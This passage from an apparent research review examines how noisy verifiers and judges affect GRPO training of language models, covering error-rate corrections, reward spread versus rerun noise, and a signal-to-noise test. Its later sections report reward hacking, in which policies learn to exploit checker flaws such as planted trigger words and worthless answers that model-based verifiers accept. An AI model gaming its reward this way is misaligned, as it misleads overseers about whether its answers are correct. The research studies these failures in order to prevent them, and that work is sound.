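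with $c_0$ the reference model's success rate and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Take a reference model that succeeds 20% of the time and a checker with 20% false positives and 30% false negatives. With $\beta = 1$, training settles at 68% without noise and 41% with it. With $\beta = 0.2$, the figures are nearly 100% and 98%. A weak penalty therefore costs little in the long run, and losses under a weak penalty probably come from stopping too early or from instability.

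El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data. They used a KL penalty but left out clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can move the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points, so part of the reported drop in performance may come from the training setup.

None of this explains why models react so differently to noise. Qwen tolerated it better than Llama in Lv and colleagues' experiments, but in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments on MATH, the Llama model was the one that barely lost accuracy.

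### Errors that occur together within a group

Natural errors lie between independent flips and whole-group flips. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly they cluster in 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote to mathematics problems, and found the correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). Eight answers then count as $8/(1+7\times0.53)=1.70$ independent ones, by the same formula that converts a panel of judges into effective votes. A partial sample from a 7-billion-parameter model gave a higher correlation of 0.66.

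How strongly errors clustered depended on the form of the answer. The correlation was near zero for answers with units written as text, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Different answers to the same question often share a form, so a rule that can't handle that form fails on several of them at once. Xin doesn't separate this effect from the effect of shared difficulty.

The figure of 1.70 is probably less bad for training than it looks, because it describes how well eight answers measure the checker's average error, while GRPO subtracts the group average and uses only the differences. If a rule rejects every correct answer in a group, the rollouts are wasted but the model doesn't learn anything false. Independent errors give some correct answers positive advantages and others negative ones. The 10% comparison by Plesner and colleagues suggests that shared errors do less damage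 than separate ones at the same rate, provided the shared errors don't recur on every visit to the same prompt.

The $1/J^2$ estimate assumes that errors on extra rollouts are independent, so correlated errors undermine it. Sampling 16 answers to a question instead of eight won't help much if the rule rejects the form most correct answers take. Adding questions or improving the rule would help more.

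### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, a simple formula makes the average reward correct again:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

With Cai and colleagues' judge, an accepted answer receives a reward of (1 − 0.336)/0.502 = 1.32, and a rejected answer receives −0.336/0.502 = −0.67. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability 0.838 and rejects it with probability 0.162, so the average reward for a correct answer is 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1. The average for a wrong answer is 0.

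This correction has no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore use the formula with Dr. GRPO, or replace GRPO's divisor with an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation. When Dr. GRPO uses one pair of error rates for all questions, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but adds no information about which answers are correct, so a reliable update still needs the same number of rollouts.

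With artificial noise at a J of 0.7, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's GSM8K accuracy from 69.4% to 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for clean training. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 59.8% to 71.0%, above its clean result of 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that larger advantages happened to suit Llama, in which case they might have improved its clean run too.

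They also corrected for three real reward models, whose error rates they estimated from labelled examples. The gains were 2.3 to 6.7 points on mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 on programming, but much of this could be chance. Applying only the reward formula in standard GRPO leaves the advantages almost unchanged, with the only difference coming from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Yet in their comparison, the score with one reward model fell from 76.5% to 72.8% when they did this. That 3.7-point difference between two practically identical methods is larger than six of the eight gains.

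The estimates themselves require many labels. To know J to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence, the bound by El Mansouri and colleagues asks for

$$m \ge \frac{2\ln 80}{0.1^2\,J^2}$$

correct answers and as many wrong ones. That is about 1,100 of each for Cai and colleagues' rule and 3,500 for their judge, so a poor checker is also expensive to calibrate. For mathematics, El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. A policy's own mistakes may fool a reward model more or less often than these do.

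Cai and colleagues developed a second method that needs only the false-negative rate. As Gupta and Joshi describe it, the method sends about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small verifier model during training and updates its estimate of that rate. When artificial false negatives depended on the answer's format, accuracy was 31.2% with the correction and 20.4% without it. With real verifiers, the two methods gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule alone. The second method corrects for average error rates and doesn't identify which questions have the wrong key. When Zhu and Kang applied it to their wrong answer keys, it failed even with the true noise rate.

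### Why random rewards raised some scores

A reward that ignores the answer has a J of zero, so training on it should not improve the model. But Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

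Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. Suppose a single update may raise or lower a token's probability by at most 20% of its value. A token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, but one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, because its limit would be 1.08. Random increases and decreases then don't cancel, and the policy shifts towards what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps on these problems, so strengthening that tendency raises the score. Rad and colleagues' theory leaves this effect out because it assumes updates too small for clipping to matter.

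Other researchers blame contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and finds gains on some models other than Qwen. It suggests that the gains depend instead on how strong the model is before training. These studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open.

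This dispute affects how to interpret the noise experiments. Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for phrases such as "first, I need to", whether or not the answer was correct. The model's score peaked above 70%, compared with 72% in their run with 40% of rewards flipped. Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't require information about correctness, so the small gap between noisy and clean training is only weak evidence that the policy learned from the noisy verdicts. A run with random rewards on the same model and benchmark would show how much of an improvement depends on a checker.

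## When is a judge's inconsistency larger than the real differences between answers?

A judge's inconsistency is larger than the real differences between answers when the answers to a prompt are close in quality, or when the judge gives nearly all of them the same score. GRPO then makes a full-sized update based mostly on random variation in the scores. The mathematics is simple, but few training experiments test this effect directly, and most of those use noise from sources other than repeated calls to a judge.

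### Reward spread and rerun noise

"Reward variance" can refer to two different things. Suppose a judge accepts answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$ on each call. If training calls the judge once per answer, the variance of the rewards for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}_y[q(y)] + E_y[q(y)(1-q(y))]$$

The first term, the reward spread, is how much the judge's average verdict differs between answers. Training needs this spread because it is the only part of the rewards that consistently differs between answers. The second term, the rerun noise, is how much the verdict varies when the judge grades the same answer again, and it adds nothing useful to training. The table applies the formula to three judges grading eight answers, of which three are correct.

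| Judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Reward spread | Rerun noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.234 | 0 | 0.234 |
| Usually right | 90% | 10% | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.240 |
| Guessing | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The last two judges have the same total variance, although one is right nine times in ten and the other is random. For 0/1 rewards, the total variance is always $\bar q(1-\bar q)$, where $\bar q$ is the overall acceptance rate. A useful judge therefore can't be distinguished from a random one by the standard deviation that GRPO calculates from one call per answer, but it can be by calling the judge repeatedly on each answer.

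Two calls disagree about an answer with probability $2q(1-q)$, so the rerun noise, which is the variance $q(1-q)$, is half the disagreement rate. In the Agent World Model test, two calls to GPT-5.1 disagreed on 4.5% of trajectories, so the rerun noise was about 0.023. Fleiss' kappa was 0.891, which means about 89% of the total variance was between trajectories. The variance between trajectories was therefore about 0.18, or about eight times the rerun noise.

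This ratio can make a judge look more reliable than it would be in GRPO training. GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt, whereas a test set usually mixes easy and hard tasks. If four fifths of the spread came from differences in task difficulty, only 0.037 would remain within a task, or 1.6 times the noise.

A judge can also be wrong when the spread is large. If it always accepts the incorrect answer "0.5 mm", that answer has no rerun noise, and the mistake counts towards the spread.

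### How dividing by the standard deviation enlarges noise

Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong. A perfect checker gives all eight a reward of 0, so there is no update. A judge that accepts each wrong answer with probability 5% will accept at least one in $1 - 0.95^8$ = 34% of such groups. When it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a perfect checker would give the only correct answer in a group. If the policy solves the question 1% of the time, 8% of groups contain a correct answer, while in 31% every answer is wrong and the judge accepts at least one.

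The mirror image occurs on easy questions. If all eight answers are correct and the judge rejects one by chance, that answer gets −2.65.

These updates cancel out over many visits if every wrong answer has the same 5% chance of acceptance, but not if the judge always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer that makes up 5% of the total. The false-positive rate, and therefore J, is the same in both cases.

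With 0/1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can favour noisy prompts only to a limited degree. The standard deviation of eight such rewards is between 0.33 and 0.50 unless they are all equal, so the division changes the weight of one prompt relative to another by a factor of at most 1.51 (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*). Scores on a finer scale have no such limit. If a judge gives seven answers 0.80 and the eighth 0.81, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single accepted answer among eight under 0/1 rewards. Without the division, its advantage would be 0.009, and the accepted answer's would be 0.875.

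Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe the general case. They write each reward as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the answer's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. GRPO then divides by approximately

$$\sigma_r = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

The next table works this through for two prompts with the same amount of noise. All values are standard deviations.

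| | Answers differ clearly | Answers nearly equal |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Noise | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Observed rewards | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Quality after division | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Noise after division | 0.45 | 0.97 |

The division changes how much each prompt counts but leaves the ratio of quality to noise within each prompt the same. Before the division, both prompts contribute equal noise, and the first contributes eight times as much information. Afterwards, the second contributes more than twice as much noise as the first. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the squared error of a prompt's normalised update. Other things being equal, the bound is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

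Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with and without the division. A reward model scored the answers. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with fixed alternatives on two benchmarks, and the table shows how often it chose the trained model's answer. Two of the three rewards also favoured answers that differed from the others in the group, in word sequences or meaning.

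| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, with division | Without | Arena-Hard creative writing, with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality and different wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality and different meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division helped in five of the six comparisons. On mathematics problems with deterministic 0/1 rewards, it made little difference, as the analysis predicts.

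This evidence comes from training, but it isn't about rerun noise, because a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors repeat. Li, Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure how much of the variance was noise. Removing the division changes the overall size of the updates, which may account for part of the gain.

Other training results favour keeping the division. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained models to recommend films and found that dividing by each group's standard deviation helped a 2-billion-parameter model with both 0/1 and fractional rewards. They had proved that the division can greatly amplify small differences in fractional rewards, and one run did fail, with a Llama model's drift from its reference copy, measured by the KL penalty, rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But when they controlled the length of the recommendation lists,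 fractional rewards trained the 2-billion-parameter model about as well as 0/1 rewards did.

### How often does noise reverse an advantage?

Noise in a judge's scores can give an above-average answer a negative advantage, and the update then makes that answer less likely. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often this happens. They assume that each score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which contains $1/G$ of the answer's own error in a group of $G$ answers. The remaining error has variance $\sigma_\xi^2(1-1/G)$.

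Let SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, be the variance of true quality within the group divided by $\sigma_\xi^2$. An answer whose quality is one standard deviation from the average then gets an advantage with the correct sign with probability

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With eight answers and an SNR of 1, this is $\Phi(1.07)$, or 86%. The table also gives the probability for an answer half a standard deviation from the average, and the average probability over all answers if quality is normally distributed.

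| SNR | One standard deviation away | Half a standard deviation away | Average over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 57% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 65% | 71% |
| 1 | 86% | 70% | 76% |
| 2 | 93% | 78% | 81% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 86% |

When a judge's noise is as large as the real differences between answers, about one answer in four gets an advantage with the wrong sign. Most of these answers are close to average, so their advantage would have been near zero even with a perfect judge. The errors are also independent, so they tend to cancel over many groups and mainly slow training down.

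The formula is theoretical, and Zheng and colleagues did not check its probabilities in a training run. They consider it a best case, because real judges have systematic biases and many answers are within one standard deviation of the average. They also argue that correlated errors make the problem worse, but an error that raises every score in a group equally has no effect on GRPO.

Their measurements show that rerun noise can understate a judge's inconsistency. They took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, changing the order, layout or wording but not the plan itself. Three judges scored the versions from 1 to 10 at temperature 0 and scored each original five times. Gemini 3 Flash gave each original the same score all five times, so its rerun noise was zero. Yet its scores for different versions of the same plan had a variance of 0.12 to 1.72,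 depending on group size and plan quality. In one case, changing only which traveller the plan discussed first raised the score from 3.5 to 5.5.

In training, every rollout has its own wording and order. The variance formula therefore counts the resulting shifts in the judge's scores as reward spread, although they are unrelated to quality.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, using four rewards. The direct reward was a single overall score. The rubric reward combined five scores with fixed weights, and the checklist reward combined yes-or-no answers. Their own reward, DecompR, scores the plan separately for each traveller and fixes the travellers' weights before it is given any plan. The table shows how much each reward varied between versions of the same plan for eight people, and how well the trained model served its groups.

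| Reward | Variance between versions | Group utility after training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 1.57 | 6.50 |
| Rubric | 0.82 | 6.31 |
| Checklist | 2.22 | 6.28 |
| DecompR | 0.75 | 7.07 |
| Before GRPO | | 6.17 |

The most stable reward, DecompR, produced the best model, and the least stable produced the worst. But the rubric was almost as stable as DecompR and still did worse than the direct score, which had nearly twice the rubric's variance. A method may have low variance only because it gives most plans similar scores, in which case the score differences between better and worse plans shrink along with the noise. DecompR also checks facts with software tools and constraints with code, so its advantage may come from accuracy instead of stability.

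### A training run in which noise dominated

The film recommendation study provides the clearest measurements from training, although its noise came from the reference answers, not a judge. On Reddit, an average of 5.3 people reply to a request for recommendations, and most titles come from only one of them. The standard method, Rank-GRPO, makes each reply a separate training example and rewards a generated list for naming the titles in that one reply.

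Before reinforcement learning, the standard deviation in scores was 0.175 from the choice of reply but only 0.022 from differences between lists. Part of the reply's effect cancels out in GRPO, because all eight lists in a group are paired with the same reply. Even so, the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of the comparisons, all eight lists received the same reward.

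Li, Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded a list for any title that appeared in any reply. In ten combinations of model and dataset, this method needed 25% to 53% as many steps to reach the accuracy that Rank-GRPO had after 2,000 steps. When they continued training until neither method improved, most of the difference in accuracy disappeared. With a 9-billion-parameter model, for example, the gap shrank from 1.46 points after 2,000 steps to 0.08. The noise had mostly slowed training, as one would expect if it cancels out on average.

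Besides removing noise, the new reward changes which lists count as good and cuts the share of comparisons with no signal from 55% to 12%. A narrower test kept Rank-GRPO's rewards but averaged the advantages over all the replies. This removed only the effect of which reply happened to be drawn in training and improved accuracy by an average of 0.93 points over three seeds (95% interval 0.83 to 1.04).

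### Judges that score everything alike

A judge with very little rerun noise can still be useless if it barely distinguishes between answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward spread makes learning slow however accurate the reward is. By accuracy they mean the share of answer pairs that the reward ranks in the right order. If $V$ is the average variance of the rewards within a prompt at the start of training, the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to

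$$V^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. Training slows because nearly equal rewards produce small updates, and Razin and colleagues show that the updates can't grow quickly enough later to make up for it. A second theorem shows that training with a reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the second reward gives a high score to one good answer that the policy sometimes produces.

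They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They used a separate, stronger reward model as the true measure of quality. They also made a reward that ranked all answers exactly as the true measure did but gave them scores that were closer together. The table shows each reward's variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy |
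|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| True measure | 0.256 | 100% |
| True measure, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, improved true quality more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of those models even worked better than the true measure. In longer runs, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. After one epoch, the correlation between a reward's variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy. These correlations describe only a handful of rewards, including the purpose-built one.

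The theorem assumes exact updates, and neither the theorem nor the experiment's training method divides by the standard deviation of the scores. GRPO does, which would stretch the squeezed scores out again, so a perfectly repeatable judge would lose much less. With an inconsistent judge, the division also stretches the noise, so low spread makes learning noisy instead of slow.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward depends on the policy, because the same reward may separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all. For example, a judge might score a weak policy's good essays well above its bad ones, but give 9 out of 10 to everything a stronger policy writes. When they trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model varied by language model.

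At the extreme, a judge gives every answer in a group the same score, which has no effect once GRPO subtracts the average. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, came close to this case in training. Their policy writes a plan, a second model with fixed parameters turns the plan into a program, and tests check the program. Half of the reward is the test result, and the other half is a quality score for the plan multiplied by how much the plan raises the second model's success rate. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplied the quality score as a prompted judge, it gave a perfect 1.0 to 573 of 600 plans (95.5%).

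| Reward | Average score on four coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.5% |
| Tests only | 52.3% |
| Tests, success rate and prompted judge | 51.5% |
| Tests, success rate and trained reward model | 54.9% |

The prompted judge gave no benefit over tests alone. Han, Shi and colleagues attribute its poor result to its nearly uniform scores, which hardly distinguish between the plans in a group. Its 0.7-point deficit against tests alone may be chance, but the few scores below 1.0 could also do harm. If all eight plans in a group pass their tests and raise the success rate equally, and the judge scores one at 0.9 and the rest at 1.0, that one plan gets an advantage of −2.65. The trained reward model's scores were more spread out than the judge's, but they were probably also more accurate, so the spread alone doesn't explain its lead.

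This judge's flip rate would not have revealed the problem, because a judge that gives 1.0 to almost everything will also repeat its scores almost every time.

### Comparing spread with noise before training

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a test that measures both quantities. They trained a model for legal, tax and news work at the information company Thomson Reuters, and many of their rewards came from judges. The test takes five steps:

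1. Choose a fixed sample of training prompts and have the policy write several answers to each.
2. Score every answer several times, with the same judge, prompt and settings.
3. Calculate the variance of each answer's scores, and average it over all answers. This is the rerun noise, $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$.
4. Pick one score at random for each answer, as if training had called the judge once, and calculate the variance between the answers to each prompt. Average this over the prompts and over many random picks to get $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}$.
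5. Calculate the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\widehat{\text{SNR}} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1}$$

The variance in step 4 contains both the spread and the noise, so subtracting 1 from the variance ratio removes the noise. A resulting ratio near 1 means the spread and the noise are about equal. If the expression under the root is negative, which can happen by chance, the measured spread is zero.

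Suppose a judge scores four answers to one prompt three times each.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 1 |

The variance between reruns of the judge on the same answer is 1. If we pick one score at random for each answer, the variance across answers is 1.33, averaged over all possible picks. Subtracting the rerun noise leaves 0.33 for the real differences between answers, so their standard deviation is √0.33 = 0.58 times that of the noise, and the noise is larger. The variance of the three-call averages is 0.67, which overstates the real differences because half of it is noise that remains after averaging.

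The ratio here compares standard deviations, whereas Zheng and colleagues compare variances, so a ratio of 0.58 corresponds to an SNR of 0.33 in their formula. At that ratio, in a group of eight, an answer one standard deviation from the average would get the correct sign 73% of the time. A real test needs many prompts, because four answers give only a rough estimate. A test with 50 prompts, eight answers per prompt and five judge calls per answer takes 2,000 calls, far fewer than a training run.

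Chen, Parker and colleagues used the test to compare judge models, grading prompts, levels of reasoning effort and the number of criteria in each call. They rejected settings in which noise dominated but did not try to maximise the ratio. They report that, in their experience, the test predicted whether a reward would rise during training, but they call it an imperfect diagnostic and give neither the supporting data nor a cut-off.

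An average over all prompts can hide the prompts on which the answers don't really differ in quality. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 everywhere, and the spread is 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half. The average spread is 1, so the overall ratio is √(1/0.25) = 2. That looks good, but on half of the prompts the update is entirely noise, and GRPO's division gives those prompts as much weight as the others. Calculating the ratio separately for easy and hard prompts would reveal this. Because spread depends on the policy, the test should also be repeated with fresh answers as training proceeds.

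The test can reject a judge, but it can't show that a judge is right. Errors that repeat on every call count as spread between answers, so a judge that consistently prefers long answers could get a high ratio. Chen, Parker and colleagues therefore separately compare judges' scores with experts' preferences. The travel-planning judge with no rerun noise would have had an infinite ratio, even though changing the order of a plan could move its score by two points. Scoring reworded copies of each answer in step 2, instead of exact repeats, would count those shifts as noise.

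## What happens when the model learns which wrong answers are accepted?

If a checker reliably accepts one kind of wrong answer and the policy can reproduce it, training makes that kind more common. A checker that accepts one wrong answer in twenty at the start of training can end up accepting nearly all of them. Accuracy then stalls or falls while the reward keeps rising. Policies have exploited both language-model judges and deterministic code in this way.

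### How a rare error spreads

Suppose the policy answers the length question correctly 20% of the time, and the checker accepts 5% of its wrong answers. If the checker accepts that 5% at random, every kind of wrong answer gets the same average reward, and correct answers gradually replace wrong ones. If the 5% instead consists entirely of "0.5 mm", which the checker accepts every time, that answer gets as much reward as a correct one, and training makes both more likely.

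In a simple model of training, the share of each kind of answer changes by a percentage proportional to its average advantage. Answers that earn equal rewards therefore stay in the same ratio, here five correct answers for every "0.5 mm", while the share of rejected answers falls toward zero.

| Rejected wrong answers | Correct answers | "0.5 mm" | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 0.95 |
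| 38% | 52% | 10% | 21% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 75% | 15% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0% | 83% | 17% | 100% | 0 |

The checker is the same in every row, but its false-positive rate rises because the policy stops writing the wrong answers that the checker catches. In the last row every answer earns the reward, so all advantages are zero and training stops with one answer in six still wrong. On a harder question, where the policy starts with 1% correct answers and 4% "0.5 mm", it ends up wrong 80% of the time, although the initial false-positive rate is only about 4%.

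Accuracy can also fall below its starting point, for instance if the checker accepts a particular wrong answer more reliably than correct ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats rising reward with falling correctness as the sign of reward hacking.

### Which errors does a policy learn?

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a perfect checker to see which ones a policy would learn. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so code could measure true accuracy throughout training. One altered checker accepted every response that contained the word "Certainly", whether or not the answer was correct. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 new problems.

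| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
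| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. The "python" rule had a very low false-positive rate at first, but it left both models almost unable to add. Rejecting a common format did little harm, because the policy learned to avoid that format and then earned rewards normally.

The two trigger words had different effects because the policy learned a way of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then usually solved the problem properly. Accuracy levelled off once almost every response passed and the rewards no longer distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. With "python", the policy wrote code and made up its output, so training reinforced a habit that produces wrong answers.

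Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage a perfect checker would give. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. About 60 more models were then trained, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger, and four were published as examples.

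| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Rare triggers with a negative advantage tended to disappear, because correct answers also earned rewards and seldom contained them. Triggers with a positive advantage spread alongside correct answers and produced a plateau.

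Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as conditional advantage times starting frequency. This product separates the two negative phrases, at −0.017 for "reason step by" and −0.008 for "let me verify". It doesn't measure how much damage a phrase does, though, because both phrases with positive products ended 17 to 21 points below "let me verify". Any trigger with a frequency of zero is harmless. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and the "python" checker trained it as well as a perfect checker did.

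A lower initial error rate can even lead to lower final accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted values, keeping only those above the true answer or only those below it, fewer wrong answers passed at first, but accuracy ended lower than with the full range. This was probably because all the errors now pushed the policy in one direction.

From 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's structure matters more than its rate. Zhang's experiment fits this view, since its leaky unit tests rewarded many wrong programs but the policy did not learn to write more of them. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and several central results come from a single run. The planted-error results held over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but they cover only arithmetic and hand-made errors.

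Using a perfect checker for one training step in ten meant that learning was delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for half the steps. In most cases, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Why a consistent flaw is easier to learn

Egashira and colleagues also tested triggers that worked only some of the time. When "python" guaranteed acceptance, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model learned the trigger, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

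A likely reason is that GRPO reinforces an answer only if its reward is above its group's average. While the policy fails most problems, a trigger that passes half the time scores above that average. Correct answers score higher still and soon raise the average above 50%, after which the trigger becomes less common. This doesn't happen to a trigger that always passes, because its reward is never below the average.

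Making a judge more consistent can therefore make its flaws easier to learn. Majority voting, for example, would raise the pass rate of a wrong answer accepted on 70% of calls, though it would lower the pass rate of one accepted on 30%. Flaws in an inconsistent judge can still be learned, because on a question the policy almost never solves, a wrong answer that passes half the time earns far more than the average. The experiment simulated an inconsistent judge with a randomised rule rather than repeated calls to a real one.

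### A better verifier that failed in training

Real verifiers have flaws that nobody planted and that a model can learn to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested verifiers on a fixed set of 8,000 answers to mathematics problems, then used the verifiers to train policies. GPT-4o labelled the fixed answers for correctness, and in a check of 1,000 labels it agreed closely with people (kappa 0.93).

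Three common rule-based verifiers had a precision above 99%, but their recall fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck the answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. With only a prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.49 on those answers. Fine-tuning it for verification raised precision to 0.73 and recall to 0.62.

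They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using each checker as the reward. At every checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions to test whether the reward still reflected correctness. The table gives each run's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at its best checkpoint.

| Checker | Accuracy | Did the reward track GPT-4o's verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% | |
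| Rule alone | 55.0% | yes |
| Rule, then prompted model | 57.3% | yes |
| Rule, then fine-tuned model | 55.6% | until about step 450 |

Around step 450, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier surged without a matching rise in the share of answers GPT-4o judged correct. That share later fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The 55.6% in the table doesn't reflect this collapse because it comes from the best checkpoint. Model-based verifiers can accept some answers with no mathematical content, and the policy had learned to write them. The fixed test didn't reveal this problem because its answers came from models that were trying to solve the problems.

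The prompted model also accepted many such answers when Huang and colleagues tested it on them directly, but the policy never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) offer a more precise account in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. Before training, they measured how often a policy wrote each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. They call the product of these two rates "exposure". If a kind makes up 2% of answers and the judge accepts half of them, it earns about 2.6 rewards (256 × 0.02 × 0.5) in a training step with 256 answers.

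Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of answer to increase sharply was the one with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The same approach explains why the two verifiers in the earlier study differed. On hard questions, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the prompted one in one of three, because the fine-tuned verifier accepted the relevant answers more often.

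Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, where an accepted answer is often the only one in its group and gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy questions. Once the first exploit filled most groups, another that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced it. The policies rarely used these exploits on their own (19 of 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned them to do so more often. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The results therefore predict which flaw a policy will exploit first, but not how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training.

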